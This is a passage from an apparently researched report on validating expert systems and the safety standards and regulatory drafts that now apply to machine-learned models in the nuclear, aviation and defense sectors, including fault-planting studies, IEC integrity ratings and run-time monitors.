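The researchers compared each tool's results on the faulty copy with its results on the reference version. They then tried to trace each difference to a fault and propose a correction. For this step they could use the project's documents and a listing of the original program, but not the reference version.

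| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults planted | 26 | 26 | 25 | 77 |
| Found with SACCO | 9 | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| Found with the completeness checker | 7 | 11 | 8 | 26 |
| Found by testing with SYCOJET | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 |
| **Found with at least one tool** | **16 (62%)** | **22 (85%)** | **17 (68%)** | **55 (71%)** |

No tool found half the faults in any version. Of the 55 faults found, 31 were caught by only one tool: 13 by the completeness checker, 10 by testing and 8 by SACCO. Preece and colleagues called the tools highly complementary and said that few faults were found more than once. This slightly overstates how little the tools overlapped, since more than one tool found the other 24 faults, or 44 percent.

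One can compare the overlap with what chance would produce. SACCO missed 47 of the 77 faults, testing missed 52 and the completeness checker missed 51. If the tools had missed faults independently, the share that escaped all three would have been:

(47/77) × (52/77) × (51/77) ≈ 0.27

If the three tools had been independent, they would have found about 56 faults together. They actually found 55, so they overlapped about as much as independent tools would. This is still a good reason to use all three, because Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that safety engineers can't take independence for granted.

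### The faults that escaped

The totals hide large differences between types of fault:

| Planted fault | Planted | Found | SACCO | Completeness checker | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong symbolic value | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
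| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 22 faults that went undetected were wrong numbers. Suppose a rule should warn the operator when a battery is above 20 degrees, but someone has typed 30. The rule doesn't contradict any other rule and nothing is missing, so neither static tool would detect the mistake. A test reveals it only if it uses a temperature between 20 and 30. SYCOJET generated its test values at random instead of close to the limits in the rules, where they would have been more likely to expose such mistakes.

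Testing did badly at finding wrong numbers, even though it had an unusually good oracle. The researchers compared each result with the reference version, so they could notice any numerical difference, while a human specialist might easily have overlooked a slightly wrong voltage. Wrong numbers may be among the most important faults to find in a system that protects equipment by comparing measurements with limits.

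The result for missing rules is weaker evidence against testing than it seems. The researchers recorded which rules fired in each test, so a comparison with the reference version could have made a deleted rule obvious. They considered this an unfair advantage and ignored such differences unless another symptom also led to the fault.

Firing more rules did not always expose more faults. In versions 2 and 3, larger test sets found more faults. But in version 1, the 38 cases designed to fire 46 percent of the rules found fewer faults than the 29 cases designed to fire 37.5 percent. Preece and colleagues saw no obvious reason for this. The larger set may have left out a few cases from the smaller one that happened to be good at exposing faults. A reviewer who compared the version 1 test sets by coverage alone would have chosen the one that found fewer faults.

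### What the checking cost

For each faulty version, Preece and colleagues recorded how long the computer ran and how long people needed to analyze the results. The last column below assumes an eight-hour working day.

| Method | Computer time | People's time | Faults found per hour of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACCO | 16 minutes | 2 hours | 5 |
| Completeness checker | 1 second | 4 hours | 2.2 |
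| Testing with SYCOJET | 2 days to generate the tests, about 1 hour to run them | 2 days | 0.5 |

SACCO's results were easy to analyze because the tool reported which rule had the anomaly and what was wrong with it. With testing, someone had to start from a wrong output and work back through the reasoning to a fault that could be many steps away. The researchers used an old workstation and estimated that a newer one could generate the largest set of tests in about an hour, after another hour of preparation, but the human analysis would still take two days.

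These figures leave out specialists' time, which could easily have been the largest part of the effort. Somebody normally has to supply the right answer for each test, but here the reference version provided the answers with no extra work. SACCO and the completeness checker also require information about which values are legal and what role each data item should play. Two specialists had given interviews of about four hours each for an earlier project, but these yielded little that SACCO could use, partly because GIBUS had been finished long before and the specialists had forgotten the details. The researchers therefore left out the checks that depended most on such knowledge. A team that wanted to use those checks would have done better to record this information while writing the rules.

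The reference version also let the researchers dismiss false alarms quickly. If SACCO flagged the same anomaly in both the faulty copy and the reference version, they assumed it was harmless and moved on. An ordinary project has no correct copy, so its staff would have to investigate each anomaly. The listing of the original program must have helped as well, because the researchers could consult a working version of the rules when looking for the cause of a symptom. Both advantages suggest that a team checking a new system would have found fewer faults in the same time.

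### From faults found to reliability

The Minnesota and Savoie studies seem to disagree about how well static checks find faults. The Minnesota checker found 19 percent of the faults planted in the implementation. In the Savoie study, SACCO found 39 percent of similar faults, or 58 percent when combined with the completeness checker. Savoie's better tools probably explain much of the difference. System size may also matter, since a small system is much easier to test thoroughly. Preece thought it almost impossible to combine the results of the five studies, because the systems, tools and planted faults all differed.

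The studies do agree that static checks and tests each find faults that the other misses. In the maneuvering-unit prototype, COVER did not report the program's most dangerous behavior, but tests exposed it. In GIBUS, testing alone would have missed 30 of the 55 faults found. The advice to run the quick static checks first and use the time saved for tests was therefore sensible, especially if the tests concentrated on numerical limits. Preece wrote that no technique had proved too weak to be worth using.

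None of the percentages measures how reliable a system would be in service. Suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a wrong answer in one case in 10,000, and an eleventh that does so in one case in 100. A method that finds the first ten has found 91 percent of the faults, but removing them only lowers the failure rate from about 1.1 percent to 1 percent. Estimating reliability would have required knowing how often each fault caused a failure in actual use, which none of the five studies measured.

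Planted faults may also differ from the ones developers make themselves. The faults in GIBUS were changes to a version that the researchers treated as correct, so each fault had a known correction. If the battery specialists had misunderstood how a battery behaves, the same mistake could have appeared in the documents, the original program and the reference version, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

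Preece proposed a much larger study, in which researchers would plant faults in many kinds of expert system at every stage of development and try each method on all of them. The study would have needed a realistic list of the mistakes developers make, which was hard to get, partly because developers did not want to publicize their failures.

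## Which methods were dropped, which survived, and why?

Few developers were using the checking tools by the time researchers had measured how well they worked. In 1997 Preece and colleagues listed eight tools released over about a decade, including KB-Reducer, COVER and EVA. They wrote in their abstract that none was in widespread use, and in their introduction that few were. The checks themselves outlasted the tools, and most of the other methods survived as ordinary software engineering.

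### What became of each method

In April 1996 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Reference Information for the Software Verification and Validation Process* (Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill, 1996), which gives guidance on checking health-care software, including knowledge-based systems for diagnosis. Its catalog lists rule checks alongside techniques for ordinary software, and includes blind comparisons with a specialist, like the one used to test MYCIN.

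Expert review survived in its simplest form, proofreading by a specialist. In a 2001 review, Preece called this the minimum for any project that collects an organization's knowledge, though arguably also the least reliable method. The panels that Culbert and colleagues proposed at NASA were more demanding because their members would take part throughout development. It is unclear whether any project kept such a panel going.

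Independent review became standard advice for safety software in general. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, an IAEA safety guide published in September 2000 recommended that the people checking a system be independent of its developers, with their own managers and budget, and preferably their own techniques and tools. For systems less important to safety, the guide allowed the two groups to share a budget.

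Requirements tracing survived best. Wallace and colleagues made it a standard task at both the requirements and design stages, though they noted that it shows where a software requirement came from, not whether the original requirement was right. Rushby's distinction between minimum and desired competency also survived. In 2001 Preece still recommended it for vehicle-loading programs, and suggested as a target for desired competency that at least 90 percent of plans come within 15 percent of the best possible plan.

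Realistic testing also became general practice. A 1997 draft of the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends simulating the controlled process for software at every integrity level. The companion volume on techniques, IEC (2000), includes figures for how much failure-free use makes existing software trustworthy enough to reuse:

- 300 runs support a failure rate below one in 100, with 95 percent confidence.
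- 690,000 runs support a rate below one in 100,000, with 99.9 percent confidence.

Both figures follow from the earlier formula for a clean record. At 99.9 percent confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n instead of 3/n.

Special life cycles for expert systems, such as Goddard's five stages, mostly lost their separate identity. Wallace and colleagues found no single standard life cycle for knowledge-based systems. Developers usually worked through a series of prototypes, but Wallace and colleagues thought that they still needed every activity in a conventional project. They matched the two kinds of work like this:

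| Work on a knowledge-based system | Matching work on ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tools and the inference engine | Early work on requirements |
| Learning from the specialist | Requirements |
| Modeling the subject | Requirements and design |
| Writing the knowledge base | Coding |
| Rewriting the system in a conventional language, if needed | Requirements, design and coding |
| Maintaining the knowledge | Operation and maintenance |

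A team would repeat the middle steps until the system was acceptable. This allowed prototypes without a new kind of project plan.

Grading by integrity became the framework for many of the other methods. DO-178B already graded aircraft software this way in 1992, so the approach did not depend on expert systems. IEC 61508 extended it to safety-related electronics in general and also contained a warning about artificial intelligence.

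### "Artificial intelligence – fault correction"

In the draft of the software part, IEC (1997) rated techniques for four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. These are some of the ratings, where a dash means no recommendation for or against:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
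| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Safety bag | – | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Formal proof | – | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests at the limits of input ranges | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

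A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after explaining why in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

The phrase "fault correction" makes IEC's entry much narrower than artificial intelligence in general. The entry covers programs that help a running system forecast faults from trends, correct them, and carry out maintenance and supervision. Their rules might come directly from the system's specification and be checked against it. One of the entry's two references is a textbook on designing expert systems. An advisory program that only diagnosed faults for an operator would not clearly fit this description.

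The entry doesn't directly explain the poor rating, and even calls this kind of support very efficient. But it refers to a warning elsewhere in the volume that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it, because only some errors can be corrected properly. Dynamic reconfiguration, which moves a system's functions to hardware that still works after a failure, has the same ratings and needs no artificial intelligence. The drafters therefore probably distrusted any software that alters a running safety system, whether or not the software uses rules.

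IEC discourages artificial intelligence for correcting faults, but in the same table it recommends the safety bag, an independent second computer that stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe. The safety bag does not judge whether the main computer's actions are correct, so it enforces something close to Rushby's minimum competency. The technique has roots in artificial intelligence research, and IEC's only reference for it is a 1980s conference paper titled *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

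The ratings did not change when IEC revised the standard in 2010, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the engineering blog of the chipmaker Analog Devices. But readers came to apply them more broadly. Milburn and Erskine (2019) cite the rating when discussing railway systems that might drive trains, control signals or schedule maintenance.

By 2024, "AI" usually meant machine learning. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that standard methods can mostly verify and validate critical software based on symbolic AI, the tradition that includes expert systems. He thinks they cannot do the same for software based on machine learning, because engineers often cannot analyze how it works inside. If he is right, the earlier warning fits today's learned models better than the rule-based programs it originally described.

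### Railways and reactors

The European railway standard EN 50128 also grades techniques by integrity level, with "mandatory" as its strongest rating, as AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains. Milburn and Erskine note that EN 50128 and its companion standards originally assumed mostly deterministic systems, whose outputs are predictable from their inputs. This assumption alone would not have excluded an expert system, because a rule base with a fixed firing order can be deterministic.

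A newer railway software standard, EN 50716, has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". At the lowest level, Basic Integrity, it makes no recommendation for or against these techniques. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, which adds guidance but does not change the ratings. *Railway Applications* describes it as too early for "less restrictive provisions" because the railway industry has no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying such systems. This wording implies that the existing entry discourages AI at the stricter levels.

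The amendment would also clarify that the ratings apply to software that performs functions on the railway, and not directly to the tools engineers use to build that software. Suggested uses for AI tools include organizing and tracing requirements and checking for inconsistencies. A learned model may therefore do some of the work that EVA's designers had planned for a rule checker, though engineers would still have to validate its output.

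In 2000 a group of European nuclear regulators published a common position on licensing safety-critical software. Nuclear Engineering International traces the need for it to the 1980s, when several projects to modernize reactor controls ran into abnormal delays and costs. There was guidance on designing such software but little on licensing it, so regulators had to improvise. They were struggling with conventional programs while researchers were asking them to consider expert systems.

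The common position has no separate chapter on artificial intelligence. The NRC reprinted the 2014 revision in Birla and Sydnor's *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (2015). The revision's 23 chapters cover topics such as tools, formal methods, independent assessment and reliability. It uses "shall" for positions that every member agreed on and "should" for practices that most members supported.

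A large rule base would still have had trouble meeting the general requirements. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the 2000 edition required safety systems, the class most important to safety, to be simple. It also required the case for safety to rest partly on the quality of the development process, on the grounds that testing cannot fully demonstrate these systems' reliability. A team that had built its rules by trial and error would have had little evidence of either simplicity or a sound development process.

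For less important systems, the regulators would consider relaxing some requirements if an analysis showed that other means could detect and correct the effects of a failure in time. Developers of an advisory system might have argued that the operator provides this protection. Johnson's objection would then apply, since a pilot or operator in an emergency may have no time to question the advice.

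The common position is still in use. According to the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's page *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*, eleven regulators and technical organizations produced the latest revision, and the regulators among them use it routinely. The NRC contributed comments but has not endorsed it for direct regulatory use.

### Rule checks under other names

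Much of what the anomaly checkers did is now called static analysis. The IEC describes this as a systematic inspection for completeness, consistency and lack of ambiguity, and includes a search for unreachable code, which is the same kind of fault as an unreachable rule in an expert system.

Another passage in the 1997 draft, under the heading of data, could also apply to rules. It covers systems whose software interprets application data that in other contexts would count as a program. An inference engine treats its rules in much the same way. The draft requires developers to verify that the data are complete, have correct values, and suit the underlying software, for instance in the order of execution. These checks could have exposed a missing rule, a wrong temperature limit in GIBUS, or the maneuvering-unit prototype's dependence on the order of its file. IEC's example is a program of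 instructions for a machine tool, so applying the passage to expert systems is an inference.

Business software offers a present-day example. The Decision Model and Notation, a format for business rules published by the Object Management Group, lets the author of a decision table declare it "unique", which means that no two rows may match the same case. With the intermediate steps removed, the original cooling advice would look like this:

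| Row | Pressure low | Floor wet | Main pump running | Backup pump running | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | – | Shut down |
| 2 | – | Yes | – | – | Shut down |
| 3 | – | No | Yes | – | Carry on |
| 4 | – | No | – | Yes | Carry on |

Rows 1 and 3 both match when the pressure is low, the floor is dry and the main pump is running, so the table doesn't always give a unique match. A program can find this overlap by checking whether the two rows have incompatible values in any column. The ONCOCIN checker did not make this comparison.

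Rows 3 and 4 also overlap when both pumps are running, but they give the same advice. The author can permit such overlaps with another setting, "any". Neither setting fills the gap when the pressure is normal, the floor is dry and both pumps have stopped. Programmers used decision tables before expert systems became popular, so the resemblance does not prove that these checks came from the expert system tools.

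Preece suggested that conflict checks could also help manage an organization's knowledge. The organization could run them on statements from different specialists and keep some of the contradictions, because a disagreement can reveal how the organization applies what it knows.

### Why so few developers used the tools

Preece and colleagues attributed the slow adoption partly to developers having little evidence that the tools worked and little information about when a particular tool would help. This was a fair complaint, but it also applied to methods that did better. Hecht and colleagues had found no general data linking any verification method to reliability, and SAIC never measured how many faults its scenarios would find. Developers of aircraft software who followed DO-178B had to trace requirements regardless, while the guidelines that recommended rule checkers had no comparable force.

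Developers do not seem to have objected to the expense of validation in general, since surveys cited by Preece and colleagues found that they spent their whole validation budgets and sometimes more. But the tools took extra work. Checking rules against facts about the subject meant going back to specialists, and the two long interviews about GIBUS yielded little that SACCO could use. GIBUS was also rewritten in another rule language, KOOL, when a European research project chose it for evaluating its partners' tools. A company that had to translate its rules before checking them might well have decided not to use the tools.

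These demands may have kept developers away, but this is an inference, and it doesn't explain why developers neglected the less demanding checks. Even without the checks that relied most on specialists, SACCO found more of the faults in GIBUS than either of the other tools and took the least of people's time.

Rewriting a knowledge-based system in a conventional language probably mattered more in safety-critical work. Wallace and colleagues state that this was especially common for real-time systems. The less procedural a program is, they explain, the harder it is to predict its flow of control or guarantee a response time. Once a team had rewritten its rules, it could use ordinary testing and analysis tools. A rule checker would still have been useful before the translation, but the reviewer would mainly have examined the finished code.

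The systems that kept their rules were mostly ones that could tolerate some mistakes. Preece writes that many knowledge-based systems offer only a "best effort" solution, which is good enough when the application is not safety-critical. This tolerance plausibly contributed to the neglect of checking tools, though Preece does not make that connection. If developers rewrote many of the most critical systems and others only gave advice, few customers would have had both a rule base and a strong reason to insist on checking it.

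Expert systems were absorbed into general guidance, which explains why the checks survived but is a weaker explanation of why the tools were neglected. The title of SAIC's guidelines named both "Expert System Software and Conventional Software", and Wallace and colleagues cited the guidelines for the conclusion that conventional techniques work for everything except the knowledge base. A developer who followed either document would still have needed some way to check the rules. The warning in IEC 61508 also cannot have caused the low use that Preece and colleagues reported in 1997, because IEC did not publish the first parts of the standard until 1998.

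Developers were already leaving checking tools unused while they were still building rule bases. The commercial decline of expert systems must have reduced the market for these tools eventually, but it came too late to be the main reason they were dropped. In 1996 Wallace and colleagues still called rules a popular and well-understood way to represent expertise, and in 2001 Preece described organizations applying expert system technology to knowledge management.

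## What do nuclear, aviation and defense authorities now ask of learned models?

As of December 2026, the US nuclear regulator and the main civil aviation regulators have no finished rules specifically for learned models, whose behavior comes from training on data. They apply their general safety rules while drafting additions. Defense departments, which own the systems they approve, rely on internal directives.

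### NASA's neural flight controller

In the 1990s, NASA's Dryden facility, where Duke had tried his ten-rule autopilot, planned to fly a neural network on a modified F-15 and needed a way to evaluate it first. Broderick (1997), working at Loyola Marymount University on a NASA student grant, proposed a method in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*. The method extended NASA's standard procedure for verifying software, on the grounds that people create networks very differently from conventional programs. The same report has a chart of artificial intelligence methods for aircraft, whose columns include rule-based methods and neural networks.

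Some of these controllers were meant to keep learning in flight, so that a damaged aircraft could find out how to fly with the control surfaces it had left. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe NASA's later work on them. Nearly all the learning methods they discuss repeat one step:

new value = old value + gain × error

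If the correct value is 10 and the estimate starts at 0, a gain of 0.5 produces estimates of 5, 7.5 and 8.75, which approach the correct value. A gain of 2.5 produces 25, −12.5 and 43.75, with a growing error. In an aircraft, such swings could make the pilot lose control. A gain of 0.05 is stable but covers only 40 percent of the distance in ten steps, and a damaged aircraft may need useful results within seconds.

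A real controller has dozens of such numbers, and their final values can depend on their starting values. The crew may have to restart the controller in flight, so its developers can't fix the starting values in advance. Learning can also go wrong when the aircraft is flying well, because the commands hardly change and the program may start learning from sensor noise.

Certification under DO-178B requires software to behave in service as it did during testing, and the standard has no explicit guidance on adaptive systems. An adaptive program given the same inputs and starting conditions behaves the same way every time, so Jacklin and colleagues did not think randomness was the obstacle. They also warned against using learning where a simpler method would do. Engineers can often calculate several sets of control settings on the ground and let the flight computer choose among them.

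Freezing a model before it flies avoids the problems of learning in flight, and aviation's current efforts mostly concern frozen models.

### Nuclear power: existing rules with gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its regulations could accommodate artificial intelligence. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply but are not themselves binding. On a page last reviewed in November 2026, the NRC still describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where clarification or guidance might help. (The agency now calls the technology "super intelligence". According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 is behind the change, and the term refers to the same systems as before.)

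Nuclear Engineering International reports that the contractor found possible gaps in 71 guides. The largest group of these assumes that a person will carry out periodic tests and monitoring. Others give too little guidance on evaluating a learned model's calculations, or don't specify whether operators should still train on controls that a program normally handles. Few of the regulations conflict with learned models, because most require an action without specifying who performs it. The exceptions include the rules on modeling emergency core cooling, which require models based on physics, so a network that predicted the right temperatures from data alone would not satisfy them.

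Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, thought the regulations were flexible enough but that checking explainability was "a little more nuanced", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). An NRC working group then considered what guidance to write, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists nine options. The group preferred staff reports, interim guidance, desk guides and a single general guide. It ranked new rulemaking, relying on industry standards and doing nothing among the least desirable options. Dennis noted that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both have trouble judging whether an application is complete.

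Dennis cited two earlier evaluations of machine learning as precedents, but not the 1995 guidelines for expert systems. No current guidance for learned models appears to cite those guidelines. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, lists many standards, including IEC 61508, but omits the guidelines. The paper defines artificial intelligence as technology that can learn from data or experience, which would exclude an expert system with fixed rules.

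### What the three nuclear regulators suggest

The joint paper carries a notice that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. It sorts uses by how much a failure would matter and how much the program does on its own:

| | The program informs or assists a person | The program acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
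| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3, such as a tool that helps design safety systems | Region 4, such as control and protection algorithms |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether anyone has time to check the output before it takes effect. Johnson worried about advisory systems whose advice a pilot or operator must follow immediately. This leaves little time for checking, so these systems are closer to region 4 than the word "advisory" suggests.

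A use that looks harmless can also affect safety indirectly. In the paper's example, a program analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its safety systems.

The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. They therefore suggest that dependability may have to come from the equipment around the model. A conventional device can restrict the model's output to a range in which every value is safe. If a valve is safe anywhere between 40 and 60 percent open, the device can keep it within those limits whatever the model recommends. This works only when such a range exists, and after an accident the safe setting may be outside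 it.

They also point out that AI may be the wrong choice, since engineering standards favor the simplest suitable technology. Where a failure would be serious enough, they expect using AI to be very hard to justify.

Regulators, plant operators and technologists reached a similar position in an international exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They worked through a mock safety case for a program that looks for anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they concluded that being able to explain a model's output was not enough where the consequences were high. One suggestion was to corroborate the output with fixed rules or a physics model.

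### A mock application

The NRC has also rehearsed a review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. The application was for a program that monitors equipment for purifying liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. A physics model, fitted to recorded data, predicts the sensor readings. When the actual readings differ from the prediction, a second part of the program ranks the faults that could explain why.

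The reviewers first asked whether the application was ready for review, and rated five properties on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Property | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Tested with the end user, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Tested continuously |
| Transparency | Black box | People have an accurate picture of how it works |
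| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in its integrity |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

They then asked more specific questions. How did the developers divide the data between training, tuning and testing? How does accuracy change as each input varies, or when someone removes a faulty sensor? When does the model need recalibrating?

Another question was how to set the prior probabilities, meaning how likely each fault is before any symptom appears. In an invented example, a symptom appears in 90 percent of cases with a certain fault and in 1 percent of cases without it. If one case in 1,000 has the fault, the symptom raises its probability to about 8 percent. If one case in 100 has it, the figure is about 48 percent. An operator might reasonably wait in the first situation and shut down the equipment in the second, although the sensor readings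 are the same.

Vilim and colleagues thought the required accuracy should depend on how errors affect the safety of the whole system, but left this for future work. They noted that the best-performing model might not make the safest system. The exercise created no requirements, and the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that its report was still a draft in March 2026.

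The NRC is also exploring how to match its scrutiny of equipment-monitoring programs to the risk. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists four factors: the component's importance to safety, whether the program describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a failure would cause, and how well proven the technology is. As of May 2026, the NRC was still developing its framework for machine learning in equipment monitoring.

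### Aviation: a proposal and a draft standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest toward actual rules. In NPA 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for applying the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is law, to aviation. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the proposal prepares for programs that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets out a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a plan for a second proposal in 2026 to apply that framework to particular aviation rules. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as part of its approach, along with a concept paper whose third issue was also only a proposal.

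The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a regulation. It distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance and are adapting existing safety principles instead of replacing them.

Both agencies could eventually accept an industry standard as a way to comply, as the FAA did with DO-178B. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on the subject since 2019. In August 2025, they expected to publish its main product, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

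The first version will cover only models that developers train on labeled examples and then freeze, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. EUROCAE plans a separate report in 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers infer a learned function from data instead of coding it from requirements. The draft standard therefore needs a substitute for tracing requirements to code. EASA uses "learning assurance", a set of activities meant to show that the training data are correct and complete and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. The draft also borrows EASA's idea of a "machine learning constituent", a defined package of hardware and software that contains at least one model, so that engineers can set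 requirements for the package as a whole.

### A traffic detector, step by step

The Air Current gives the example of a camera system that recognizes other aircraft, birds and drones. The details and figures below are invented to illustrate what each part of the evidence involves.

The developers begin with the operating domain, the conditions in which they claim the system works. These are daylight, no rain, visibility of at least 5 kilometers, and traffic between 500 meters and 3 kilometers ahead. They divide the domain into four backgrounds, three positions of the sun, five kinds of aircraft and four ranges of distance, which makes 240 combinations.

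The training data must cover all of these. A million images from one airport in summer might not include a white glider against a cloud. People also have to label the images correctly, because the model will learn their mistakes. AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, listed basic questions about certification, including how to determine that a data set is correct and complete.

The developers must keep some of the images out of training and use them for testing. All images from one flight should go into the same set, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and testing a model on a frame next to one it was trained on is almost the same as testing it on its training data. By the formula for a clean record, about 300 independent encounters without a miss support a claim that the model misses fewer than 1 percent. Supporting that claim separately for each combination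 would take about 72,000 encounters.

During training, the developers record the data, settings and starting values so that they can repeat the process. They then compare the model's errors on the training images with its errors on new ones. If it misses 1 percent of aircraft in the training images but 6 percent in the new ones, it has partly memorized its examples. Once the results are good enough, the developers freeze the model and check that it gives the same answers on the aircraft's own computer.

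Next the developers look for weaknesses that do not show up in the average. If the model misses 40 percent of aircraft in one of the 240 combinations, and all combinations are equally common, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. They therefore report each combination separately. They also blur the images, change the brightness and simulate a dirty lens to find out how much disturbance the model tolerates.

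In flight, a run-time monitor checks whether the system is still inside its domain. It can turn the detector off in rain, flag images unlike those in the training data, and reject impossible results, such as an aircraft that jumps a kilometer between frames. It cannot catch every error, because a model that misses a glider in a clear image produces the same output as it would for an empty sky.

The last part is to limit what the system may do. It can add a symbol to the pilot's display, but it cannot steer the plane or remove the symbol for an aircraft that the existing radio-based equipment has reported. A short conventional program can enforce these limits, and engineers can verify it in the ordinary way. If the system misses a glider, the pilot should then be no worse off than without the camera. But the nuclear regulators warn in their paper that people who trust such a system completely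 may stop checking it, and a pilot who looks out of the window less often loses some of the protection that the limits were meant to preserve.

Replacing the camera or retraining the model means revisiting much of this work. AVSI also asked how much retraining a change of sensor would require, and whether a simple monitor could work for very complex models. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US national transportation library, still treats how to certify such systems with confidence as an open question.

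### Defense directives

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the department but is not a law for outside companies. It covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use learned models. The January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Parnas had argued that nobody could test a missile defense this way before a war.

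The directive also contains something like an operating domain. A weapon must complete its engagement within limits of time and place that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from its operator before continuing. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Changes made after operational testing, which would include retraining a model, require further verification and testing.

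Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, an internal directive on artificial intelligence, in November 2024. It covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life.

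## Which of the old methods and lessons apply to learned models?

An old checking method works on a learned model only if the model meets the condition that made the method work for rules. Few authors directly compare expert systems with learned models. Schweiger and colleagues do so for aircraft, contrasting the expert systems of the 1980s with today's trained networks, whose requirements are implicit in the training data instead of written in a document. Ladkin draws a similar distinction between symbolic AI and machine learning. Most of the other comparisons below, including those in the table, are inferences, not these authors' conclusions.

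| Old method | What it needed | Does a learned model meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | Knowledge that a specialist can read | Only partly |
| Static checks for anomalies | Rules in a formal language | A network is formal, but most of the old anomalies don't apply to it |
| Minimum requirements | A precise statement of what is unsafe | Often for a controller, seldom for a general-purpose assistant |
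| Validation scenarios | The same behavior in a test as in use | Doubtful for the most capable language models |
| Ordinary verification of the inference engine | Conventional code around the knowledge | Yes |
| Planted faults, to measure the methods | Faults like the ones that really occur | As uncertain as it was for rules |

### Reading what a model has learned

A specialist can judge an expert system's rule by reading it, but can't judge a neural network this way because its weights are numbers, and the largest models have trillions of them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do.

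The most optimistic case comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. (A neuron is a unit that combines several numbers into one.) Many researchers had thought that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this view to flaws in the early networks and weak tools for studying them. In one early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

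Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the figures come from audits that Goodfire itself calls preliminary. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding each neuron would be like reading each rule separately, and reviewers who read rule bases that way often missed what the rules did together.

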